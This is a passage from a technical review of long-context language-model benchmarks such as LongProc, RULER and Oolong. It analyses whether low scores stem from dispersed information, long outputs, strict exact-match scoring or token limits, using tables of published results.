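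Having to check the whole list greatly reduced some models' accuracy but barely affected others. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4 went from 95% to 93%. Jain and Velingker write that most models lost a lot of accuracy, but in their results only Gemini and MiniMax-M2.7 fell by more than three points. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve, because it had refused some of the easier questions.

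The difference was much larger for a harder pair of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found a run of five words in alphabetical order 97% of the time, but only 23% of the time when asked for the longest such run. GPT-5.4 fell from 62% to 12%. The run was the same in both versions, but the second question doesn't give its length, so the model has to compare every run in the list and remember the longest so far. The second question therefore requires some extra tracking as well as checking the whole list, and the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the drop.

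Jain and Velingker also kept the input at 128,000 tokens but used shorter words, so that the list had 60,000 words instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4's score on the five-word question fell from 92% to 10%. The number of tokens can't explain that drop. Much of the problem may be the amount of reasoning the search takes, because the most common cause of failure in Jain and Velingker's tests was reaching the output limit. Gemini also reached its output limit on Oolong.

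Current models can use most of a long input on some tasks. Pham and colleagues gave 700 memos to GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen of the memos contradicted facts that could be worked out from the others. When the model read the memos directly, it named exactly those 15 in 44% of attempts. It could hardly have done this if it had skipped much of the text.

For Oolong, judging explains perhaps 10 to 15 points of the loss at most, and missing answers explain a large part for some models. The rest comes from a mix of counting and covering. Adding the labels left the full text of every entry in place, so the models still had to do both. Giving them only the labels, dates and users would keep the count the same but make the input much shorter. If scores stayed low, counting would be the main cause.

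### Why RULER's word counting revealed less

RULER's two word-counting tasks also depend on most of the input, and some weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly on them. But frontier models now get nearly everything right on RULER, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls it "largely saturated" for them. They still have room to improve on the synthetic half of Oolong.

RULER requires no judgement because the model only has to match words such as "apple", whereas Oolong requires it to work out each review's label. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because models still did badly on Oolong when they were given the labels.

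The size of the margin between right and wrong answers is a better explanation. In RULER's common-word task, each right answer appears ten times as often as any wrong one, so a rough estimate of the frequencies is enough. Oolong questions often require an exact number, or a comparison within one month or among a few users, so a small error changes the answer. Kim and colleagues' harder word lists have a narrower margin, and the near-zero scores on them also support this explanation, though strict scoring is partly responsible for those scores.

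RULER's answer prefix also makes a model less likely to refuse or to use up its tokens labelling entries, two of the most common failures on Oolong. Miscounts in RULER also have little effect on the headline average.

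## Long outputs built from dispersed information

The questions in Oolong and CorpusQA depend on much of the input, but their answers are only a word or a number. Ye and colleagues built LongProc to test whether models can also write long outputs, up to about 8,000 tokens, from information spread across the input. In early 2025 the best models got almost everything right when the output was about 500 tokens long, but roughly half or less when it was thousands of tokens long. These results are the best-known evidence that models with high recall scores do badly when information is dispersed, although some of LongProc's tasks involve very little searching.

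### Outputs with only one correct version

Long writing is hard to grade. One earlier benchmark, for example, asks for an article on the history of the Roman Empire. Two good articles may not share a single sentence, so someone has to judge each one. Other researchers have joined many short problems into one prompt, which produces a long output that is easy to check, but no part of it depends on any other part.

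Ye and colleagues instead use what they call procedural generation. The prompt contains an input and a procedure, and together these determine the whole output. The output is a list of entries, such as the rows of a table or the legs of a journey, and each entry satisfies

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = π(*X*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *X* is the input, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct *i*-th entry and π is the procedure. Given the input and all the earlier entries, only one next entry is correct, so a script can check the output without any judgement of quality.

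The formula allows each entry to depend on everything before it, but most of LongProc's entries depend on much less. When a model copies a web page into a table, the earlier rows show how far it has got but don't affect what the next row contains, so a wrong phone number makes only one row wrong. When it follows a route, the next leg depends only on the city it has just reached, so a wrong city can make the rest of the route wrong.

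### A table of garages and a route from Lille

For the table task, Ye and colleagues took pages from 56 real websites and removed the styling and scripts. One page lists British garages, and the model has to extract the name, address, type and phone number of each garage whose type is "Independent Garage". The first correct row contains the name AAK Autoservices, its address at a business park in Kent, its type and its phone number.

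In the page's code, each garage's name and address come first, then a customer rating, then its type and phone number. The model has to check the type before it starts the row. The facts for each row are close together, but the ten matching garages are spread down the page among garages of other types.

A row counts as correct only if every field matches, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. The score is the F1 of the rows, which combines the share of the model's rows that are correct (precision) with the share of all correct rows that it found (recall). If a model lists nine of the ten garages and gets one phone number wrong, its precision is 8/9, its recall is 8/10 and its F1 is 84%.

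In the route task, path traversal, the input is a shuffled list of one-way connections between cities. In one item, the model has to give a route from Lille to Bromsgrove. It finds the sentence "You can travel from Lille to Abingdon by ferry" and writes "From Lille, take a ferry to Abingdon." Then it looks up Abingdon, which has a bus to Augsburg, and continues through Lecce, Vladivostok and many other cities. The sentence about leaving Vladivostok is the first in the list, but the model doesn't need it until the fifth leg.

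Every city has exactly one outgoing connection, so the model never has to choose between routes. The difficulty is finding the right sentence among many that differ only in the names and the means of transport. Each line of the answer takes about a dozen tokens, so the longest routes, which average 5,800 tokens, probably have several hundred legs. An error in any leg of a route reduces the score to zero.

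The lengths also suggest that most of the listed connections are on the route. Each sentence in the list is nearly twice as long as a line of the answer, and the input is about twice as long as the output. The task therefore has high scope as well as evidence that is hard to pick out.

### The other four tasks

Besides translating pseudocode into C++, models have to track what a person in a story believes. In one story, Carol puts some tweezers on a pedestal in the playroom and leaves. While she is away, Leon moves them to a rack in the pantry. Carol believes they are still on the pedestal until she walks into the pantry and sees them. For each of the story's 41 steps, the model has to record where Carol is, where the tweezers are, whether she can see them and where she thinks they are.

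The last two tasks are searches. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to reach a target. With 44, 48, 35 and 6 and a target of 25, a solution is 48 − 44 = 4, 35 − 4 = 31, 31 − 6 = 25. Under the procedure in the prompt, the model must try pairs of numbers and operations in a fixed order and backtrack from dead ends, which can take thousands of tokens. In travel planning, the model uses a similar search to arrange visits to several cities, given fixed days for some of them and a list of direct flights.

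The table shows the average input and output lengths at each level, in tokens. The level names are upper limits, so the average output at the "8K" level is often much shorter than 8K tokens.

| Task | 0.5K level, in / out | 2K level, in / out | 8K level, in / out | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to table | 12K / 0.5K | 23K / 1.3K | 38K / 3.7K | Each correct row (F1) |
| Pseudocode to C++ | 0.4K / 0.3K | 0.9K / 0.7K | none | Program passes every test |
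| Path traversal | 1.2K / 0.5K | 4.8K / 2.0K | 12K / 5.8K | Whole route correct |
| Belief tracking | 2.0K / 0.5K | 2.5K / 2.0K | 4.1K / 7.9K | Whole record correct |
| Countdown | 5.6K / 0.5K | 5.6K / 1.7K | 5.6K / 6.5K | Final equations valid |
| Travel planning | none | 6.0K / 1.2K | 6.0K / 5.3K | Final plan meets every condition |

For the two search tasks, the script checks only the final solution. A model that finds the three equations immediately gets full marks, so these tasks don't require a long output, though most models presumably need one to reach the answer.

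Ye and colleagues list high dispersion as a feature of the whole benchmark. It's hard to see how this applies to Countdown, where the only information specific to the problem is four numbers and a target. Nearly all of its 5,600 input tokens must be instructions and solved examples. In their comparison of the tasks, they mark Countdown as not requiring access to information in the input. The travel problems are also short. In belief tracking and pseudocode translation, the model reads the input in order, one line or step at a time. Only path traversal and the table task come close to having facts scattered through a long document. Countdown and travel planning make up two-fifths of the average at the 8K level, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that a model struggles with dispersed information.

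### Scores in early 2025

Ye and colleagues tested 23 models. The next table gives six models' average scores at each level and their scores on the five tasks at the 8K level. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model | 0.5K average | 2K average | 8K average | Web page (8K) | Path (8K) | Beliefs (8K) | Countdown (8K) | Travel (8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
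| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 | 70.0 | 81 | 28 | 46 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 | 65.5 | 34 | 0 | 67 | 24 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 46.4 | 31 | 7 | 47 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.6 | 57.5 | 24.9 | 51.7 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 | 52.1 | 1 | 0 | 34 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The three averages don't cover the same tasks, because travel planning has no 0.5K level and pseudocode has no 8K level, but this makes little difference. On the four tasks with all three levels, GPT-4o averages 96.0, 81.4 and 41.6, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 91.1, 81.6 and 56.3.

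At the 8K level, 19 of the 23 tested models didn't get a single route right, and 21 didn't get a single belief record right. According to the paper's introduction, all of the models "largely fail" at this level, which is fair for most of them but understates how well Gemini 1.5 Pro did. It completed 81% of the longest routes, each probably hundreds of legs long, without a mistake. So a model from 2024 could very reliably look up scattered facts one after another while writing thousands of tokens.

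Some of the declines are too sudden to be a gradual effect of length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every belief record right at the 0.5K level and only 1% right at the 2K level, though the average input grew by 500 tokens. A model that made no mistakes in 100 short records should get far more than one in 100 right when the records are four times as long. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps the model started to abbreviate the longer records, which would make them wrong.

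Ye and colleagues conclude that scores fall more steeply in tasks that require long-range reasoning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's results support this. Between the easiest and hardest levels, it lost 64 points on belief tracking and 48 on Countdown, but only 16 on path traversal and 11 on the table task. GPT-4o fits this pattern less well, losing twice as many points on path traversal, which requires no deduction, as on Countdown. The table task also gives partial credit, which makes any decline in its scores smaller.

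### What GPT-4o got wrong

Ye and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4o's failures on each of three tasks at the 8K level. In the table task, GPT-4o skipped rows or stopped after the first few in eight cases and made up details in seven, such as adding a wrong street name to an address. In belief tracking, 19 of the 20 errors were wrong conclusions about where a person or object had moved. In travel planning, it invented direct flights in ten cases, and in eight it failed to explore an option or lost track of the partial plan.

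They count the skipped rows, made-up details and invented flights as recall errors, and most of the rest as reasoning errors. Of the 60 failures, 25 are recall errors and 27 are reasoning errors. They read the same number of failures for each task, so this split doesn't measure how common each kind of error is overall. It does show that finding information was only part of GPT-4o's problem.

Even some of the recall errors may have little to do with finding information in a long text. The printed travel problem is short and lists its eight direct flights in one sentence, so a model that invents a ninth has probably lost track of the list during a long search. A model that stops after the first few rows of a table may have found the other rows but not written them. Ye and colleagues group these unfinished tables with tables that are missing rows from the middle, which makes it hard to tell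 how many rows the model overlooked.

They also say that GPT-4o performs almost perfectly at the 2K level and rarely makes these errors there, but it scores 77 on both path traversal and belief tracking, failing nearly a quarter of the time.

### People on the same problems

To check that the tasks are reasonable, some of the paper's authors solved 35 problems at the 8K level from each of the two search tasks. None of them worked on a task they had helped create. They got all the Countdown problems and 91.4% of the travel problems right. On the same problems, GPT-4o scored 68.6% on Countdown and 14.2% on travel, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.3% on Countdown and 40.0% on travel.

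The gap is large enough to hold despite the small sample, and it shows that the problems can be solved. But the people were researchers who knew the benchmark, and they attempted the two tasks that involve the least reading. They could also use shortcuts instead of writing out a long search, since only the final solution counts. There is no human score for path traversal or belief tracking, where a person would have to copy out hundreds of lines without a mistake. Many careful people would probably fail at that too, at least on the first attempt.

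### The comparison with RULER

An appendix to the LongProc paper sets three of its tasks beside RULER. The lengths in the table are input and output together.

| Model | Web page, 42K | Path, 17K | Beliefs, 12K | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 0 | 0 | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 | 0 | 0 | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 34.0 | 0 | 95.6 | 91.3 |

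GPT-4o's score of 75.4 on the table task seems to be a mistake that remains in the latest version of the paper. The full results give 65.5, and only that figure produces GPT-4o's published average of 38.1 at the 8K level. It also matches the average of the model's scores on the two halves of the task, 78.1 for extracting every row and 52.8 for filtering them.

The contrast is large even with the correction. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.5 on RULER with 64,000 tokens but never produced a correct record of a story when the input and output together came to 12,000 tokens. Its RULER score therefore does not show that it could handle every task of that length. Ye and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difficulty of processing "diffused information".

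The zeros on belief tracking can't support that explanation, because a model scores zero whether it makes one mistake in each record or a hundred. RULER would give partial credit for many such answers. Belief tracking is also a poor test of whether models can find scattered facts, because its input is short.

The table task is a fairer comparison because the model gets credit for each row. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 points lower on it than on RULER at 64,000 tokens. Most of that gap, 46 points, was already present at the easiest level (0.5K), where the page averages 12,000 tokens and the table 500. For GPT-4o, only about nine points of the 30-point gap were present at that level, and the rest appeared as the pages and tables grew.

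### Routes of only four steps

A later experiment gives better evidence that similar, scattered facts can cause failures even when the output is short. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used path traversal with routes of just four steps and lengthened the input by adding cities. Scores for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, fell from about 60% at 4,000 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

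RULER scores barely reflect this. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Qwen3-8B's RULER scores as 96.3 at 4,000 tokens and 91.8 at 16,000 with its reasoning mode off, and 94.7 and 86.1 with it on. Its RULER score without reasoning fell by less than five points over that range, while its score on the short routes fell by 40 or more.

The four-step routes are perhaps 50 tokens long, so output length does not explain the low scores. Strict scoring, which requires all four steps to be right, explains some of them. If the steps are equally hard and independent, a model that completes 60% of the routes gets each step right 88% of the time, and one that completes 20% gets each step right 67% of the time. The drop from 88% to 67% is much smaller than the drop from 60% to 20%, but it is still a real decline in looking up one sentence.

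As the input grows, the four needed sentences move further apart, but the number of nearly identical sentences around them also grows, so distance may not be the cause either. RULER's hardest retrieval tasks are similar because their whole input consists of competing needles, and Qwen3-8B may have scored below its average on them.

The *DySCO* experiments also examined Qwen3-8B's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model writes a new one. A small group of these, called retrieval heads, specialises in finding relevant text. On most steps, they still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at lengths where the model usually chose the wrong one. But the total weight on that connection had fallen sharply, as the growing number of other connections took up more of the attention. Giving more weight to the text that the retrieval heads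 pick out raised the model's scores on two other long-input tests by up to 25% in relative terms, with no further training.

### Do long outputs still defeat current models?

There seem to be no published LongProc scores for the leading models of 2026. The project page by Ye and colleagues still describes the original comparison of 17 models, and the 23 models in the latest paper all date from early 2025 or before. Later researchers have mostly used LongProc for other purposes. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which studies how much memory long inputs require, kept only the settings where 8-billion-parameter models do reasonably well. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used LongProc material to test how well models judge other models' work.

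Results on similar tasks suggest that the 8K level is now achievable. In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), models run simple programs by writing out every step. On the long programs, GPT-4o scored 74.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.2, while the newer DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 97.0. Not all newer models did well, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 46.2. All of these models are now old, and the strongest current ones would probably solve most of LongProc.

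Longer procedures still cause trouble for some models. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares five-step procedures with 95-step ones. Averaged across models, the share of replies with an answer the grading script could read was 24.6 percentage points lower for the 95-step procedures. Some models were much more robust than others, so the average is a poor guide to how the best ones perform.

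Where current models do fail, the outputs are often far longer than LongProc's. The AI company micro1 gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four commercial extraction products 225 documents with an average of 358 pages. The task resembles the garage list, but a complete answer has about 88,700 fields. The company reports that the main difference between the systems was whether they could finish. With the usual output limit of 128,000 tokens, a single reply would have about 1.4 tokens for each field, so most such tables don't fit, however well the model reads the document.

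Long chains of dependent steps can also be hard when the input is short. The problems in *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, have short inputs and answers but take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve. Leading models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Stronger models have since appeared, but these results show that a model can score low on a long task without having to gather dispersed information.

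### Summaries of 100 documents

Most people who give a model many documents want a summary or a report, and neither has a single correct version. *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to grade such summaries by generating the source documents.

"Summary of a Haystack" starts with a topic, such as three students discussing an upcoming exam, and has a language model divide it into subtopics. For each subtopic, the model writes several specific facts, called insights. One insight under stress management is that a student suggests the Pomodoro technique, a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. The model then writes about 100 documents, each containing a chosen set of insights, and every insight appears in at least five documents. The documents for one topic total about 93,000 tokens.

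The system must answer a question, such as what the students say about managing stress, with a bulleted list of 200 to 300 words. The prompt specifies the number of points, and the system must cite every document that supports each one. A grader gives each insight 100 for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage and 0 if it is missing. Citations are scored by F1, which is high only if the system cites most of the right documents and few wrong ones. The joint score multiplies each insight's coverage score by its citation score, then averages the results.

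In a worked example with three insights, the summary fully covers the Pomodoro technique but cites documents 79 and 80. Only 79 is correct, and the summary misses four other documents that mention the technique, so the citation score is 29. The summary partly covers a meditation app, with a citation score of 73, and omits breathing exercises. Overall, the summary's coverage score is 50 and its joint score is about 22.

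GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had joint scores below 20 when they read all the documents directly. Laban and colleagues estimate that people score 56. Even systems that were told which documents were relevant scored more than ten points below the human estimate, so finding the documents was not the only difficulty.

Low joint scores can give the wrong impression of the summaries. A summary that covers every insight perfectly but cites only one of five correct documents for each would score 33. It might still satisfy a reader who only wants to know what the students said, though the missing citations matter more to someone who wants to know how many conversations support each claim.

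Researchers can disagree about the task's dispersion because each insight is repeated in several documents. By the original definition, this repetition lowers dispersion, and Ye and colleagues put the task among the benchmarks with low dispersion and short outputs. But the repetition also makes the task harder, because the model has to find every mention to get the citations right.

### Reports and news articles

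*LongWeave* (2025) tests longer writing, including sales reports and news articles that models must write from supplied material while following detailed guidelines. Output quality fell substantially as the inputs grew, especially for those two kinds of writing. The average score of Qwen-Long, a model built for long documents, fell from 49.5 to 29.8 across the benchmark's four length settings.

Its scores on the seven tasks ranged from 12.7 to 78.9, so the kind of writing mattered even more than the length. Small reasoning models often failed in a different way, repeatedly copying large chunks of the input while reasoning and running out of tokens before finishing. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, was among the stronger performers.

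These results make it less likely that LongProc's declines are specific to its rigid formats and rules. But when a sales report is based on more material, the model has to search more text, get more figures right, and reconcile them with more guidelines. We therefore can't tell from *LongWeave*'s scores how much of the decline comes from having to find the figures.

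## Separating dispersion from output length, scoring and reasoning

Ye and colleagues attribute the gap between RULER and LongProc scores to dispersed information. But LongProc's tasks also require far more output, some involve reasoning at every step, and in two, an output with any mistake gets no credit. Each of these differences would lower scores even if all the evidence were in one paragraph. Together they probably explain a large part of the gap, though one comparison within LongProc suggests that dispersion matters too.

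### Changing one thing at a time

To see the effect of either dispersion or output length, one has to compare tests that are similar in the other. The table sorts some of the tests described so far by both properties. "High dispersion" here means that the evidence is hard to find for any reason, including disguised wording or similar text around it.

| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
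| Low dispersion | Plain needle test; RULER's single needle in essays | LongProc's Countdown, belief tracking and pseudocode |
| High dispersion | NoLiMa; WildTrace; LURCH's scattered questions; four-step routes | LongProc's path traversal and filtered web tables |

Critics of recall tests mostly compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. Both properties differ between the two, so the comparison can't show which one matters.

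In the left-hand column, where outputs are short, spreading out the evidence lowered scores by about a point in LURCH, while disguising it lowered GPT-4o's score by 30 points in NoLiMa. In the top row, there is little to find and only the output grows. Countdown's prompt has the same average length at every level, yet GPT-4o's score fell from 99 to 67 as the required search grew from 500 tokens to 6,500. In belief tracking, which also has a short input, GPT-4o's score fell from perfect to zero. Neither decline can be due to facts being scattered through a long document.

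### Long outputs with almost nothing to find

In 2024, many models struggled to produce long outputs for reasons unrelated to reading. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None could write much more than 2,000 words. When the request went above 10,000 words, the average length fell because more of the models refused.

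Bai and colleagues traced the limit to fine-tuning, the late stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of examples, capped at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with longer outputs, the limit rose above 10,000 words. A model with such a limit may cut a long table short even if it has read the page well. But the limit depends on the task. GPT-4o stopped at about 2,000 words in these tests but completed a third of LongProc's longest routes, which are considerably longer than that.

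Following instructions over a long output is a separate problem. *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on writing texts such as a weekly diary or a plan for a 100-floor skyscraper. The prompt includes a few requirements, such as a gym on the 34th floor, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9 and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The model has to apply each requirement in the right place, perhaps thousands of tokens later, but it doesn't have to search a long document to find them.

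GPT-4o mini wrote 97% of the entries but met only 33% of the requirements. It met 35% of the requirements in the entries it wrote, so stopping early explains very little of its low score. GPT-4o often gave a few sample entries instead of the whole text. It met 43% of the requirements in the entries it wrote, but 24% overall. Across the models, adherence fell markedly once the output passed about 4,000 tokens.

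Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the same name, *LongGenBench*, to a different test, in which a model answers dozens of questions in a single reply. GPT-4o got 91.1% of school maths problems right when it answered them one at a time, but 75.6% with 35 in one prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 86.2% to 85.0%. No answer depends on an earlier one, and each question contains everything the model needs to answer it. Ye and colleagues nevertheless class this test as high in dispersion, presumably because the model has to use the whole prompt.

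All four commercial models did worse on the later problems, but Liu and colleagues had sorted the problems from shortest to longest, so the later ones were probably harder. They also limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, or about 117 per problem, which leaves little room for reasoning steps. Some of GPT-4o's drop in performance may come from having to shorten its reasoning.

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) extends the requests to 100,000 tokens or 500 sections. Most models came reasonably close to the requested length when it was below 10,000 tokens or 50 sections, but fell short on longer requests. Only LongWriter-llama3.1-8B, a small model trained on long outputs, reached the maximum. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the same model met only 14% of the requirements, fewer than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Training a model to write long outputs doesn't seem to make it follow instructions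 in them.

### How small error rates become low scores

Exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect output, can turn a small error rate into a very low score. If a model gets each entry right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* entries right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows the chance of a perfect output.

| Accuracy per entry | 10 entries | 100 entries | 500 entries |
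|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

RULER gives credit for each item, so a model that finds 99% of the items scores 99 however many there are. RULER's lists also have at most ten items, so even under exact match, a model with 99% accuracy per item would score about 90 on a list of ten.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task a model can complete. Setting *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives

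*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. Two models that both score about 99 on a short test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can complete.

This arithmetic explains much of the contrast between RULER and belief tracking. The printed example of a belief record has 41 steps and is about as long as an average record at the 2K level, so records at the 8K level should have about 160 steps. GPT-4o scored 95.6 on RULER with 64,000 tokens of input. If it got each of 160 steps right 95.6% of the time, it would complete fewer than one record in a thousand, so its 95.6 on RULER and its zero on belief tracking could reflect the same reliability per item. By the same reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 28 on belief tracking, would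 have got about 99.2% of the steps right.

### Whether errors also become more frequent

Ye and colleagues tested this explanation. They used accuracy on outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to calculate how fast accuracy would fall if the error rate per entry stayed constant. Most models did worse on longer outputs than this predicts. GPT-4o, for example, completed 77% of the belief records at the 2K level. With a constant error rate, it would have completed about 36% at the 8K level, but it completed none. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the constant-rate pattern on belief tracking and path traversal. Its belief score fell from 71 to 28, almost exactly as predicted.

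Differences in difficulty between stories can't explain GPT-4o's shortfall, because a model would keep succeeding on the easier stories and its average would fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Differences between models slow the decline in the same way. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on five-step arithmetic procedures to 20% on 95-step ones, whereas a constant error rate would have left it near zero.

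However, the error rate didn't need to rise much to produce GPT-4o's score of zero. Its score at the 2K level implies 99.4% accuracy per step, and at 97% it would complete fewer than one in a hundred 160-step records.

A second experiment excludes the effect of earlier mistakes. Ye and colleagues divided each correct output into four equal parts, gave the model all the earlier parts, and had it write the next one. On both path traversal and belief tracking, accuracy was lower for the later parts. The parts are the same length, so strict scoring affects them equally.

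This is good evidence that errors become more frequent as the output grows, but it doesn't support dispersion as the explanation. In path traversal, the list of connections is shuffled, so the sentences needed for the last quarter of the route are no more scattered than those for the first. The difference is how much text the model has already written. Counting that text as a new source of dispersion, because it adds hundreds of similar lines that the model has to look past, would make dispersion increase with output length by definition, so the two couldn't be tested separately.

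Scores also fall on tasks that don't require a perfect output. In the table task, which gives credit for each correct row, GPT-4o's average fell from 87.0 at the easiest level to 65.5 at the hardest. But at the two harder levels only, Ye and colleagues added a version of each page in which the model has to leave out some of the rows. On the pages without this filter, GPT-4o fell to 78.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 81.3 to 77.5, and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.6 to 55.7. The average page grew from 12,000 tokens to 38,000 and the tables became several times longer, yet the unfiltered scores fell by only four to ten points, which is small compared with the collapses under exact match.

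GPT-4o's score also fell from 91 to 24 on travel planning, with inputs of the same average length. Only the final plan counts in this task, so strict scoring of a long output can't explain the drop. But Ye and colleagues assigned problems to levels by the length of the prescribed search, and a long search usually means that valid solutions are rare or come late in the search, so the problems at the hardest level are probably inherently harder.

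### Models that never finished

Some of LongProc's low scores reflect the token limit more than the model's ability. Ye and colleagues limited reasoning models to 16,000 tokens per answer, including the reasoning. On the hardest Countdown problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, scored slightly lower than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

| Model and task (8K level) | Finished | Correct among finished | Score |
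|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 78% | 71% | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Countdown | 52% | 98% | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, travel planning | 82% | 6% | 5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, travel planning | 36% | 61% | 22 |

The reasoning model got nearly every Countdown problem right when it finished, but it ran out of tokens on almost half of them. With a larger budget, it could have scored between 51 and 99. The unfinished problems were probably harder, so it might not have solved them all. The ordinary model had a smaller budget, 10,000 tokens, and failed to finish 22% of its answers.

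Missing answers also account for a growing share of failures as procedures get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, they made up 29% of failures at five steps and 43% at 95 steps.

### Longer procedures with the same search

Sinha and colleagues kept the search the same while making the procedure longer. Their prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested almost always got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record after 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

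Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the more mistakes even the largest models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It didn't affect the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering.

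In LongProc, a model continues from its own mistakes, so self-conditioning may have contributed to the low scores. It can't explain the decline over the four parts of an output, because the earlier parts were correct in that case.

Models that reason can complete long procedures. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 got each step right about 99.99% of the time. Each step includes looking up a word's value, so by 2025 a model could do thousands of lookups in a row with very few mistakes.

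*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which a model computes an MD5 checksum through 196 steps of dependent tool calls. A mistake in any step would almost certainly make the result wrong. However, the system repeats the basic arithmetic and takes the most common answer rather than relying on a single pass.

Current models still do worse on longer procedures when the steps are hard. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one movement sets off the next. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to roughly a fifth of its score on short ones, although it fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool. These failures involve physical reasoning, so they are weak evidence about how well models find information.

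In *LEAD* (2026), giving the model each step of a long procedure in isolation improved reliability more than just shortening its input. This suggests that the amount of text is only part of the problem.

### Evidence for dispersion itself

The best evidence that dispersion matters in long outputs comes from comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions of LongProc's table task. In the filtered version, the model might have to extract only the action films on a page instead of every film. Both versions use the same pages and give credit for each row. The filtered table is shorter, which should make it easier to produce.

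| Model (8K level) | All rows | Filtered rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 52.8 | −25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7 | 38.4 | −17.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 62.5 | −15.0 |

With the filter, the wanted rows are sparser and separated by similar, unwanted rows, which is dispersion in the original sense. The filter's effect is also much larger than the four to ten points the same models lost on unfiltered pages as the pages and tables grew.

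But the model also has to judge whether each row meets the condition. Suppose a page lists 40 garages, of which ten are independent. A model that copies perfectly but misjudges one garage in ten will on average miss one independent garage and wrongly include three others, which gives an F1 of 82%. To lose a third of its score, as GPT-4o did, it would have to misjudge about one garage in five. That error rate seems high when the page states each garage's type, though other pages may have harder conditions. Misjudged rows probably explain only part of the drop.

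*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) compares tasks with the same number of rules and steps. The model follows rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", where "cat" and "desk" are states. One set of 80 rules has two states with 40 actions each, and the other has 40 states with two actions each. Over 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed on the right path in about half of its runs with the first set and in all of them with the second.

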